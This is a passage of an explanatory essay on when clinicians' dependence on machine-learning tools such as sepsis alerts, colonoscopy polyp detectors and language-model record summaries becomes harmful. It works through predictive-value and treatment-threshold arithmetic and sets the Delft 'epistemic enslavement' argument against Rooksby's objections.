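# Clinicians' dependence on machine learning: when it becomes harmful and who must prevent it

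## Machine-learning tools in clinical work and what it means to depend on them

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program fits its rules to past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. In medicine the examples are patient records, scans and text, and the resulting tools estimate who is about to deteriorate, mark suspicious spots on an image, or draft a summary of a patient's history. Doctors and nurses increasingly work with several of these tools at once, inside hospital software that also holds most of what they know about a patient. This raises the ethical questions of when a clinician's dependence on such a tool becomes harmful and who must prevent that. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have given one answer, which starts from workplaces where people cannot check a system's output. Others reply that good doctors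 have always deferred to reliable instruments, or that the real problem begins when a doctor cannot give reasons for what she does. All of these positions assume something about what the tools are like and what it means to depend on them.

### Three kinds of tool

The usual example of a prediction tool is software that warns of sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection. Sepsis often develops within hours, no single test confirms it, and blood cultures take a day or two. Treatment is fairly straightforward once a doctor has diagnosed it, so an early warning would be very useful. Many hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk as new measurements arrive and alerts a nurse or doctor when the risk passes a set level.

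Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, was one of the first such systems to use deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) in an emergency department. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) is an anthropologist's study of the project shortly before it went live, based on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. The team trained the model on 80% of 51,697 past admissions and kept the rest for testing. The model used incoming lab results, vital signs and medications to calculate a score, which placed each patient in one of four bands, from "no risk" to "septic". The study is now dated and shows what the designers intended more than what happened afterwards, but few accounts describe in such detail what people have to settle before an alert can appear on a ward.

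Image-detection software can assist a doctor during a colonoscopy. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, and the software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which at least one adenoma is found. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review whose single author chose the studies by judgement, reports that such software raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients. The gain came mostly from adenomas under a centimetre, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer.

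Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produce text by continuing other text. A model can summarise a long patient record in one page, or use symptoms and test results to list possible diagnoses with reasons. Whether this makes anyone better at diagnosis is much less clear than it is with polyps. The only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez identified gave 50 physicians six written cases and let some of them consult GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it is odd that the doctors who could consult it barely gained from it. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the trial is little guide to what a current model can do alone.

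Sánchez guesses that this is because one tool's output is easy to check and the other's is hard, but notes that the guess is untested. An endoscopist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while a physician can check a proposed diagnosis only by doing much of the diagnostic work herself. For dependence, this difference probably matters more than the accuracy of either tool.

### How many clinicians use them

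The best 2026 figures come from the United States, mostly from surveys in which doctors describe their own habits. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Its headline figure of 81% slightly overstates how many use AI. The detailed results in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) show that 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, and that another 9% did not know which applications their practice offered.

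Doctors most often reported using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%). Thirty per cent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Over two years, the share using it to summarise the charts they diagnose from rose from 12% to 28%, and the share using it to help with diagnosis itself rose from 12% to 17%.

Other estimates are higher. In November, Doximity, a physicians' network that offers AI tools, published a survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, its use is spreading from paperwork to clinical tasks such as searching the literature. OpenEvidence, a company whose product answers doctors' medical questions, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day, a figure cited by O'Reilly in *More than 80% of physicians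 use AI professionally* (2026). Both companies have an interest in reporting high use. The AMA figures seem more reliable, though they are also self-reported.

Hospitals, rather than individual clinicians, adopt much of this software, buying it or switching it on for everyone who works there. By 2024 most US hospitals ran prediction models inside the electronic record. In the same year 31.5% had generative AI (software that writes text) built into the record and 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. "Ambient" tools listen to a consultation and draft the note. By June 2025, 62.6% of hospitals that use Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic records, had adopted them, according to a study summarised in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. A doctor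 in such a hospital may never have decided to use machine learning, yet she sees a model's score when she opens the patient list.

### How a digital ward shapes what a clinician knows

*Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of US hospitals had a certified electronic record in 2008, and that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had one by 2024. A prediction model works only from that record. If a nurse notices that a patient has gone grey and stopped talking, the model's score will reflect this only if someone types it in and the developers included the field it is typed into. The gap is serious for sepsis. One clinician told Elish that diagnosing sepsis often comes down to gut instinct, but the team built its sepsis model from labs, vital signs and medications.

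Someone also has to decide which past patients count as cases of the disease. Winter and Carusi (2022), in *(De)troubling transparency*, studied this at a British referral centre for pulmonary hypertension, a rare and dangerous lung disease, where clinicians and developers were building a screening algorithm together. Those involved insisted that any claim about the algorithm's performance would depend on where the labels came from and whether clinicians had curated them. The study draws on three interviews, so it can't show that development usually goes this way, but it does show how much of the tool's content consists of decisions made by a few people. Doctors who use the finished tool in other hospitals will mostly lack those clinicians' knowledge of what the labels mean.

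When an ambient tool drafts visit notes and a language model later summarizes a year of them, the doctor on call reads a summary of text that colleagues signed but did not write.

Machine-learning tools also affect the order in which patients get attention. With Sepsis Watch, a clinician was meant to review the scores on a tablet, move worrying patients to a watch list, and use it to track which treatments they had and had not received. The tool's usefulness depends heavily on the alert threshold. One doctor told Elish that staff will ignore an alert that goes off too often, but that a threshold set too high risks harm to a patient. Duke had already had the first problem with an earlier, cruder warning system, whose alerts nurses dismissed 63.4% of the time. Even when staff heed the list, attending to the patients at the top leaves less time for those at the bottom.

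A ranking can also be wrong in a way no one can see from the list. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that picked out patients for extra care. The program predicted costs well, but its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program ranked Black patients too low. When the auditors simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

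Machine-learning tools can also influence a clinician before she has formed her own view. A thermometer or a lab analyser gives her a number to interpret, but the newer tools, as Sánchez points out, supply the interpretation, such as a risk band or a suggested diagnosis. The philosophers de Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, argue that such an output affects diagnosis even where everyone regards it as mere support, because it suggests one particular way of reading the patient's condition. For example, a doctor who sees a "high risk" sepsis warning before examining a patient may read a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis when she might otherwise have put it down to pain.

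This argument is conceptual and not a field result, but de Boer and Kudina also describe a real case. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was trained on data from one New York hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its recommendations leaned towards American prescribing, whereas Taiwanese patients often get lower doses to limit side effects. The oncologists could notice this because they already knew how they would have treated the patient.

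The display often gives clinicians little basis for questioning a tool's output. The Duke screen could show which readings were abnormal but not why the score was high, and the team called its own model "totally uninterpretable". Philosophers call a system opaque to a user who cannot follow how it reached its output. Some of the Duke physicians did not mind this, saying that the causes of sepsis are obscure anyway and that what matters is whether patients do better.

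An alert also comes with a suggested course of action. Hospitals treat sepsis with "bundles", sets of measures that guidelines prescribe together, and the Duke team designed its tool to fit the federal guidelines. The watch list tracked which treatments were still outstanding. Elish does not describe software that enters the orders by itself, but adding that would be a small step. Many record systems let a hospital store a group of orders, with the usual choices already ticked, so that one click places them all. A clinician can accept them in seconds, but if she disagrees she has to untick boxes and may have to type a reason. She is free to refuse, but following the alert is now easier than departing from it, and an item left open on the watch list looks like an omission, whatever her clinical judgment.

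Doctors may find it hard to judge an alert's accuracy from their own cases. If a sepsis alert goes off, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never develops sepsis, the treatment may have prevented it or the patient may never have been going to develop it. The record looks the same either way, so the doctor can't tell whether the alert was right. The more consistently a ward's staff act on its alerts, the less they can learn from experience about how accurate those alerts are.

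The same thing can corrupt a model during training. Elish retells a well-known case in which a model rated pneumonia patients who also had asthma as less likely to die than those with pneumonia alone. The data did show this pattern, but only because doctors had been sending the asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. The model did not account for this practice, so anyone who used its score to decide who could safely wait would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

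A hospital can get around part of the problem with a test that a doctor in the middle of a shift cannot run. The Duke team first ran Sepsis Watch in a "silent period", when the model computed its scores but staff didn't see them. No one treated a patient because of an alert, so the scores could be compared fairly with what happened later. Even then, one of the project's leads claimed only that the model predicted the first episode of sepsis in patients admitted to that hospital and not yet in intensive care. They would have to test it again for another hospital.

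### What a single alert is worth

People often confuse three measures of an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. When a sepsis alert goes off, the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to be septic, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures. The positive predictive value does measure this, because it is the share of alerts that are correct in the population where the hospital uses the tool.

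If a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and 5% of patients on the wards using it have sepsis, then 100 out of 2,000 patients are septic and the tool flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 1,900 patients who are not septic, which is 285.

| | Septic | Not septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 285 | 365 |
| No alert | 20 | 1,615 | 1,635 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

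Of 365 alerts, 80 are right, or about 22%. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here that gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.1425), or 0.219, so about 22% of alerts are right. This figure depends mostly on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. On a ward where 20% of patients are septic, 57% of the same tool's alerts are right. Where only 1% are septic, the figure drops to 5%. This variation is one reason why staff on a ward can learn so little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure.

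An alert with a predictive value of 22% is still informative. It gives the doctor reason to raise her estimate of the patient's risk from 5% to 22%, while for patients without an alert the risk falls to about 1.2%. With a disease that kills this quickly, a risk of about one in five may well be enough to order tests or even start treatment. To use the tool well, a clinician needs to know both that it is informative and that nearly four out of five alerts are false.

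Real tools can perform worse than the one in the worked example. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes. Its positive predictive value was 12%, which means roughly seven alerts in eight were false. Hospitals had been using it routinely without recognising this, which Sánchez attributes to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, with no view of the whole population. The worked example supports this explanation. On a ward of 20 patients, the doctor can expect one septic patient and three or four alerts. If she treats everyone the tool flags and they all recover, she still cannot tell whether the positive predictive value is 22% or 12%.

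### Epistemic dependence

In his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. She can do so even if she lacks those reasons herself and might not understand them.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors that reported a measurement of the lifetime of charm particles. Collecting and analysing the data took more years of work than one physicist has, and more specialities than one physicist can master. No single author could vouch for the whole result, and each accepted most of it because competent colleagues had done that work. If people know only what they can back with their own evidence, then it seems that nobody knew the result, including the people who published it. Hardwig thought it more sensible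 to accept that it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself. On his account, experts routinely depend on others, and doing so is not a vice of lazy or ignorant people.

The idea needs one adjustment to apply to software. The physicists had reasons that a sceptical colleague could have asked for, whereas a sepsis model has a track record instead. A clinician is therefore epistemically dependent on a tool when she has good reason to accept its claim because the tool is likely to be right, but cannot assess the claim herself. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a track record can stand in for reasons, and much of their dispute over dependence stems from this disagreement.

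Clinicians often use these tools without depending on them in this sense. An endoscopist who looks at a marked spot and recognises an adenoma has used the software, but she believes the adenoma is there because she can see it. When the software marks nothing, she has no spot to inspect, and if she moves on faster because of that, she is relying on a claim she has not checked, that there is nothing there. She can therefore depend on the same tool at some points in an examination and not at others.

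Trust is an attitude, and either trust or dependence can exist without the other. People at Duke told Elish that "the Duke brand" would strongly influence how far other hospitals trusted the tool, but a good name may or may not be a good reason to think that a particular model works on a particular ward. Clinicians who trusted the Epic model before anyone had tested it relied on it, but they probably had no good reason to think it was right, which the definition of dependence requires. A wary doctor can depend on a tool she dislikes because she knows that its record is excellent and has no other way to judge.

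Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence counts against it. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and experiments have since produced it in radiologists and other physicians. It differs from dependence because it involves mishandling evidence the clinician has. A dependent clinician may have no contrary evidence to neglect, so she need not be making any mistake.

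Under this definition, it also matters which claim the clinician accepts. In the worked example, an alert gives her good reason to believe that the patient's risk of sepsis is about one in five, provided that someone has measured this on wards like hers. It doesn't give her good reason to believe that the patient is septic, since that is probably false. She depends on the tool for the risk estimate. She can examine the patient and order a lactate test, but she can't recompute the score or recover the 22% from her own experience. If the screen displays "septic" instead of "one in five", she may come to depend on a claim for which no one has good reasons.

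Whether someone can assess a claim also depends on when and where they must do it. Suppose a language model condenses 400 pages of records and the summary mentions no allergy to penicillin. The doctor could check the records if she had a free afternoon, but not at three in the morning with a patient who needs an antibiotic within the hour. For that decision, she is as dependent on the summary as if the records did not exist. The Delft philosophers use the term "artificial epistemic niche", with four conditions attached, for a highly digitised setting in which people must decide on information they cannot check there and then. The doctor has good reason to accept the summary if such summaries are nearly always right. Hardwig's definition does not settle the moral question of whether she is then free to do anything else.

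## The argument that dependence can oblige clinicians to comply

The Delft philosophers argue that in some settings a clinician is not free to go against the system, and that this makes her dependence harmful. The idea began with Jeroen van den Hoven, who wrote in the 1990s about computerised workplaces in general. One of his cases was a French police patrol that shot and killed a driver because a computer had wrongly led them to think the car was stolen.

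Computers let people reason and decide beyond their unaided abilities, a gain that van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, calls "epistemic empowerment". He worries that users may find that "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". An intensive-care doctor with a good prediction tool may learn that a patient's circulation is about to fail before she could have seen it herself, and still have no idea why. She can act on the warning, but she can only partly answer for what she does.

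### Four conditions for an artificial epistemic niche

Van den Hoven's 1998 chapter, *Moral Responsibility, Public Office and Information Technology*, set out four conditions that he takes to be together enough for a niche. This leaves open whether a workplace that meets only three might be nearly as bad. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) summarises the conditions before arguing against him.

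The inscrutability condition holds when users can't monitor what all the computers in a system are doing, either because they have no access or because there is too much to keep track of. A current example is NarxCare, American software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids and shows the score to doctors and pharmacists. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) point out in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that its inputs are not fully public. They cite work by Oliva, who says the score draws on criminal records, whether the patient has experienced sexual assault, and how far she travelled to a doctor or pharmacy. A doctor who sees a high score can't tell whether it reflects drug-seeking or the distance the patient travelled.

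Pressure here means that there is very little time, the decision can't be put off, and no one outside the niche can be brought in to help. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, give the example of a system that Hyland and colleagues built for intensive care. It helps staff step in early by predicting circulatory failure, in which the heart and blood vessels no longer supply the organs properly. Suppose it warns about a patient who still looks stable. The doctor can start treatment or wait, but waiting is also a decision, and the worse one if the warning is right.

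The error condition covers several ways a system can go wrong without the user noticing. The designers may have built in false assumptions about the world. The software may be brittle, meaning that it fails badly on cases slightly outside those it was made for, or it may contain bugs. Testing can't rule all of this out, and connecting several systems can produce behaviour that nobody planned. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio retell a case, reported by the journalist Maia Szalavitz, in which a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful gynaecological disease, because of her high NarxCare score. It later turned out that her pet's medication was on her record and had raised the score. Possibly every component worked as intended and the mistake came from combining the records. The designers' assumptions can be wrong too. In one study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, 20% of the patients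 whom such scoring had flagged for apparently shopping around among doctors and pharmacies had a cancer diagnosis, which is a legitimate reason to see many doctors.

Van den Hoven derives the opacity condition from the other three. People normally judge how good an expert is by talking to her. A junior doctor who doubts a consultant can ask for her reasons, raise an objection, see how well she answers it, and then ask someone else. A clinician can do none of this with a sepsis score. A language model replies to questions, but its replies are a weak test because they come from the system whose reliability is in doubt.

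This is wider than the usual sense of opacity. A doctor who cannot follow a consultant's thinking might still have plenty of ways to judge whether the consultant is worth listening to. Rooksby doubts that the opacity condition is separate from the others, and she may be right, since van den Hoven infers it from them. But this condition matters most for what follows, because it is about the means a clinician would need to justify disagreeing.

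### Epistemic enslavement

Van den Hoven calls the resulting position epistemic enslavement. A user is epistemically enslaved to a system if she depends on it epistemically and works inside a niche that includes it. Both conditions are required. Someone who accepts the theory of relativity because physicists do depends on them, but she isn't enslaved, because she doesn't have to make urgent decisions based on the theory. A doctor under pressure in an emergency department isn't enslaved to the software that marked a fracture if she can see the fracture on the X-ray herself, because she doesn't depend on the software.

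As Rooksby reconstructs the argument, an enslaved user lacks intellectual autonomy because she doesn't know the grounds for the claims she accepts. So she can't decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others. Both abilities are part of moral autonomy, so she lacks that too. Van den Hoven concludes that if the system is wrong and disaster follows, she caused the disaster but is not morally responsible for it.

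Suppose the doctor responds to the intensive-care warning by starting a drug to support the patient's circulation, and the drug disturbs his heart rhythm and he dies. When his family asks why she gave it, she can tell them that the score was high and that such scores are usually right. But they want to know what it was about him that made the drug necessary, and she can't tell them because she never knew. For van den Hoven, an agent in this position no longer meets an expectation that people have had of moral persons at least since Kant, that they think for themselves.

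The 1998 argument also relies on a psychological claim that is harder to accept. Van den Hoven holds that people can't choose their beliefs, and that training teaches users to treat the system's model of their domain as accurate. He infers that a user in a niche has no choice but to believe the output. Rooksby replies that people can act on an output they don't believe. People who have responded to an alarm they thought was false will probably agree with her. The later Delft argument doesn't need the claim, because it concerns what a clinician ought to do, whatever she believes.

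### Why refusing can be wrong

In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (2025), Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven apply the idea to life-critical health care. They ask when reliance on a system amounts to epistemic dependence, and when that dependence becomes harmful. Their argument can be set out in four steps, and its opening premise comes from the 2023 commentary by Pozzi and van den Hoven.

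1. A medical system of this kind is arguably the most advanced technical support available, so a clinician has a moral reason to follow its output. Only solid independent grounds could justify departing from it.
2. In some settings she can't assess at the point of care whether the output is sound.
3. Not following it would then be a moral risk that she can't justify there and then.
4. So she has a moral obligation to comply.

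The reason to follow the output is only prima facie, meaning it holds unless something outweighs it. Doctors have many such reasons, including guidelines, a colleague's advice and a patient's request, and a doctor can set any of them aside if she has a better reason. The niche is special because it stops her from finding one. Her reason to comply is no stronger than it would be in a quiet clinic, but there she could order a scan, read up on the condition or ring a specialist, and any of these might give her grounds to refuse. When she can do none of them, she has no reason to set against the prima facie one, so it becomes an obligation.

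One objection is that the argument seems to count equally against complying. If the clinician can't assess the output, following it is also a risk she can't check, so why should only refusal need justifying? The reply has to be that the tool has a good record in cases like this one and her unaided judgement has a worse one. If so, she can justify complying by pointing to the record, but has nothing comparable to justify refusing. So "most advanced" is too weak for the opening premise. The Epic sepsis model was advanced enough, but its record was poor. The premise should be about tools shown to be reliable on patients like hers.

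There is some evidence that such tools exist. In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues compared intensive-care clinicians with published machine-learning models at predicting circulatory and respiratory failure. The models did notably better, but the results are preliminary, and at least two of the researchers, Faltys and Lyu, also worked on the circulatory-failure system that Pozzi and van den Hoven use as their example, so independent confirmation would be worth having. The finding isn't surprising, though, because intensive care produces a huge number of measurements per patient, and a model, unlike a doctor, can process all of them continuously.

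*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study by researchers outside Delft, reaches something close to the opening premise. Some of the clinicians interviewed saw AI tools for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as an "expert guide". The paper argues that clinicians ought to treat patients on the best information available, so if everyone accepts that the AI is the expert, it is hard to justify ignoring it. This is an interpretation of the interviews and not evidence of the tools' accuracy, but it suggests that the obligation can arise from the role people give a tool as well as from its measured performance. A hospital that presents software as the expert therefore makes it harder for clinicians to disagree with it, even if the software doesn't perform well enough to justify that status.

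Doctors can have a duty to act on something they don't know to be true. They regularly have to treat diseases that they don't know the patient has, because waiting until they know would be too dangerous. The Delft argument therefore also survives the objection that doctors often don't know whether an opaque system's output is true. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that they often don't, and it may well be right. Its example is an opaque system that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will come back. The system might be malfunctioning, the doctor can't check whether its output is correct, and the stakes are high. The paper argues that these facts together undermine the doctor's knowledge, even if the system is very reliable.

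### A worked decision

The strength of the obligation depends on some numbers. The following calculation is my illustration, not the Delft authors', and I chose the harms to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that a doctor has to choose now between treating a patient for sepsis and not treating him, and that missing a case of sepsis is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Call the probability of sepsis p. If she doesn't treat, the expected harm is 9 × p. If she does, it is 1 × (1 − p). Treating is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.1. In general, if missing a case is R times as bad as treating needlessly:

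treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + R)

With R at 9, she should treat anyone whose risk of sepsis is above 10%. The alert in the earlier example is correct 22% of the time, so if it is all she has to go on, she should treat a flagged patient even though he probably doesn't have sepsis.

She may of course have other evidence. The usual measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how common a finding is among patients who have the disease divided by how common it is among those who don't. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is useless, and the closer it is to 0, the more strongly it counts against the disease. To use it, one turns the probability into odds:

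odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

After the alert, the odds of sepsis are 80 to 285, or about 0.28, and the treatment threshold is 1 to 9, or about 0.11. To bring the odds below the threshold, she needs a finding with a likelihood ratio below about 0.4. A finding present in 30% of flagged patients with sepsis and 75% of flagged patients without it would have a ratio of 0.4, which is roughly at that limit.

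In the example, "solid independent grounds" means evidence that lowers the patient's risk enough to justify holding off treatment. Suppose she notices that he is in pain, which might explain his fast pulse, and this finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.6. His risk falls to about 14%, and she still has to treat. If she finds something with a ratio of 0.3, his risk falls to about 8%, and she can justify holding off. So she has some room to use her own judgment, but a vague feeling that he looks all right isn't enough.

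Without the tool, the patient's risk would be 5%, and the doctor would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 2 to justify treating him for sepsis. After an alert, she needs evidence to justify not treating him. If the tool doesn't flag the patient, his risk is about 1.2%, and she would need evidence with a ratio of about 9 to justify treatment, which is much stronger evidence than she would have needed before the hospital installed the tool.

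The bar also depends heavily on the ward, even with the same tool and the same harms:

| Patients on the ward with sepsis | Alerts that are correct | Evidence needed to justify not treating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | None, since the risk is already below 10% |
| 5% | 22% | Likelihood ratio below about 0.4 |
| 20% | 57% | Likelihood ratio below about 0.08 |

On the ward where one patient in five is septic, very little that she could notice at the bedside would justify refusing. Greater accuracy has the same effect as higher prevalence. As developers improve a tool, more patients benefit from it, but the clinician has less room to disagree with it. Better engineering therefore won't remove the problem, which is probably the most uncomfortable part of the Delft position. Clinicians have more room to disagree with a bad tool. If only 12% of alerts are correct, as with the Epic model, evidence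 with a ratio of about 0.8 is enough to refuse, and almost any reassuring sign would do, provided the doctor knows that the figure is this low.

The calculation is harder than it looks when the model is opaque. Suppose the doctor sees that the patient's temperature is normal and takes this as evidence against sepsis. If the model's alert already accounted for his temperature, she would be counting the same fact twice. To weigh a finding properly, she needs to know whether the model has already used it, and she can't tell this from an opaque tool. Her safest grounds for disagreeing are therefore things that aren't in the record, such as how the patient looks or what he has just told her.

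The first of two important assumptions is the ratio of harms, which is a value judgement. If missing sepsis were only three times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold would be 25%, and an alert that is correct 22% of the time would not be enough to require treatment. Whoever sets a tool to recommend treatment has already judged how these harms compare, so a doctor who complies accepts that person's values along with the probability. A duty to accept a well-measured probability seems much easier to defend than a duty to accept a stranger's view of which harms matter most.

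The other assumption is that she has only two options. If a blood test could settle the matter in twenty minutes and the patient could safely wait that long, she should order the test and would not yet have to decide whether to comply. The pressure condition rules out such cases.

### Where the argument applies

The same tool can therefore fall under the argument in one situation and outside it in another. The argument applies most clearly to a validated warning of circulatory failure in intensive care, because the doctor can't reproduce the prediction and has no time to wait. It applies almost as clearly to a sepsis alert on a busy night, but less so when the doctor has time to examine the patient and get a test result back. It doesn't apply to software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, because the doctor can check a mark by looking and so has no obligation to accept it.

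A doctor may or may not have to rely on a language model's summary of a long record, depending on her alternatives. The earlier patient, for example, needs an antibiotic within the hour. If another drug would work as well as penicillin, the doctor can give that one, and it won't matter whether the summary has missed a penicillin allergy. She has to rely on the summary only if penicillin is clearly the best drug and delay is dangerous. At an outpatient appointment, she can ask the patient about allergies instead.

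High stakes alone don't oblige clinicians to comply either, as a hypothetical case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) shows. In it, a well-tested system recommends treatment for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill up to 30% of untreated patients. For a 75-year-old patient with a small clot, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease, the system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but an experienced doctor would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

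Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma use the case to argue against a general rule that clinicians should defer to AI. The doctor clearly has no duty to comply here. Clots this small may not need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. The patient is stable and has told the doctor about bad experiences with blood thinners, information the system may not have. The system performs only about as well as human clinicians, so its record gives her no special reason to defer. If she turns out to be wrong, monitoring gives her a chance to change her decision. Pozzi is an author of both papers, and the two are broadly compatible, since the 2025 argument is about settings where none of these conditions hold.

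The breast cancer prediction is a harder case. An oncologist usually has days or weeks to decide on further treatment, so the pressure condition is not met, and she can consult as many colleagues as she likes. But if none of them can check the prediction either, the extra time helps her little, and she is about as dependent on the tool as the doctor in intensive care. Van den Hoven's conditions are sufficient for a niche, and he can accept that there are other niches, but the Delft emphasis on what a clinician can check "then and there" makes cases like this easy to overlook. The argument most clearly does not apply when clinicians have both the time and the means to check an output, such as a suggested diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm before treatment starts.

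A moral obligation to comply is also different from pressure to comply. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that, under the English law of negligence, a doctor doesn't become liable merely because she declined to follow an AI prediction. Among other things, using the device would first have to be lawful and clinically appropriate. So a doctor could have a moral duty to follow an output without having a legal duty to do so.

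NarxCare seems different, because although it illustrates inscrutability and error well, the moral case for obeying its score is weak. The doctor can usually talk to the patient, examine her and find out why she travelled so far. According to Oliva, doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and may even lose their licence, so most who comply are probably protecting themselves. That is understandable, but it doesn't mean they are morally required to comply.

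### What compliance does to a professional

If the argument works, a clinician who complies is doing the right thing, and the patient will usually be better off. The harm Pozzi and colleagues have in mind is instead to the clinician's status as a medical professional, both as someone with knowledge and as someone accountable for her actions. Pozzi and van den Hoven's 2023 commentary describes physicians in this position as having very little space to think critically or take genuine moral responsibility.

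Pozzi and Santoni de Sio help to distinguish three problems that may arise when doctors lose control over a decision. It may become unclear whom to blame if the decision goes wrong, doctors may be unable to justify it to the patient, and they may be less able to live up to the standards of their profession. Only the problem of blame depends on something going wrong. Suppose a doctor follows a hundred sepsis alerts, is right to follow every one, and no patient comes to harm. She still can't explain to most of those patients why they in particular needed antibiotics, and none of the hundred decisions depended on her medical judgement. A study that measured only survival would not detect either of these problems.

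Patients can also lose what is normally their only remedy for a score they think is wrong, which is to convince their doctor. That remedy works only if the doctor is free to depart from the score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study by Leichtling and colleagues in which clinicians who saw a worrying prescription profile for a new patient reported declining to prescribe, except for acute conditions that they could verify. Chronic pain often can't be verified, so patients with it had little to offer but their word. Pozzi and van den Hoven warn that medicine could slide back towards paternalism, treating patients as objects of care who have no say in it. The danger seems greatest where the patient's own account is central, as with pain. It seems much smaller for an unconscious patient in intensive care, where the argument for compliance is strongest.

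### Why the authors turn to design

If the Delft argument is right, telling clinicians to be more critical of what they see on the screen is bad advice for someone already inside a niche. She has no means of criticising the output, and if she departs from it anyway to show her independence, she takes a risk with the patient that she can't justify. The advice might help against automation bias, but a clinician who is dependent in the harmful sense has no contrary evidence to attend to.

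Pozzi and colleagues end with the design of the niche because the conditions that create the obligation are features of a workplace, and people can change at least some of them in advance. In the worked example, a warning an hour earlier might leave time for a blood test. A screen that listed the measurements behind an alert would let the doctor see whether the model had already taken her own observation into account. These changes would not make the model more accurate, but they would give her a better chance of finding grounds that would justify refusing.

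Pozzi and van den Hoven describe the designers' duty as a second-order responsibility, an obligation to shape the niche so that medical professionals can keep their autonomy and responsibility. Doctors share this duty, individually and together, because they must ensure that their working environment allows them to do what they ought to do. In earlier work, van den Hoven called this the meta-task responsibility of both users and IT professionals.

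## The case that deferring to a reliable tool is ordinary and justified

According to the Delft argument, a duty to comply harms the clinician. Its critics reply that people act every day on things they can't check, and are usually right to. On this view, a doctor who follows a well-tested tool is in much the same position as a driver who trusts a mechanic. If the tool is better than the doctor, following it may be good medicine. The two camps overlap. Juan Durán, who defends the use of opaque tools, works at Delft, and his co-author Karin Jongsma later wrote with Pozzi about disagreements between clinicians and AI.

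### Rooksby's objections to enslavement

Rooksby argues that van den Hoven's definition would make nearly everyone epistemically enslaved to something. She can't check the work of her mechanic or of the people who made her power tools and glasses. A layperson often can't question such experts properly, and they may have made mistakes that she has no way of finding. Van den Hoven's enslavement differs from this ordinary dependence only by adding time pressure. Rooksby also doesn't think it matters much that the "expert" is a computer. Ordinary equipment can also fail without its designer or builder being to blame.

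This is a problem for the 1998 claim that enslaved users are not morally responsible, since people would then be responsible for far less than anyone supposes. It is less of a problem for the 2025 argument, because Pozzi and colleagues object only to dependence that leaves a clinician morally obliged to comply, and such dependence can be harmful even if it is common.

But the objection does leave them with an awkward case. Suppose the hospital laboratory reports a potassium level high enough that the patient's heart could stop. The doctor can't repeat the measurement herself, a normal heart tracing wouldn't rule out the danger, and there is no time to send another sample. She ought to treat the patient, and hardly anyone thinks that relying on the blood analyser damages her standing as a professional.

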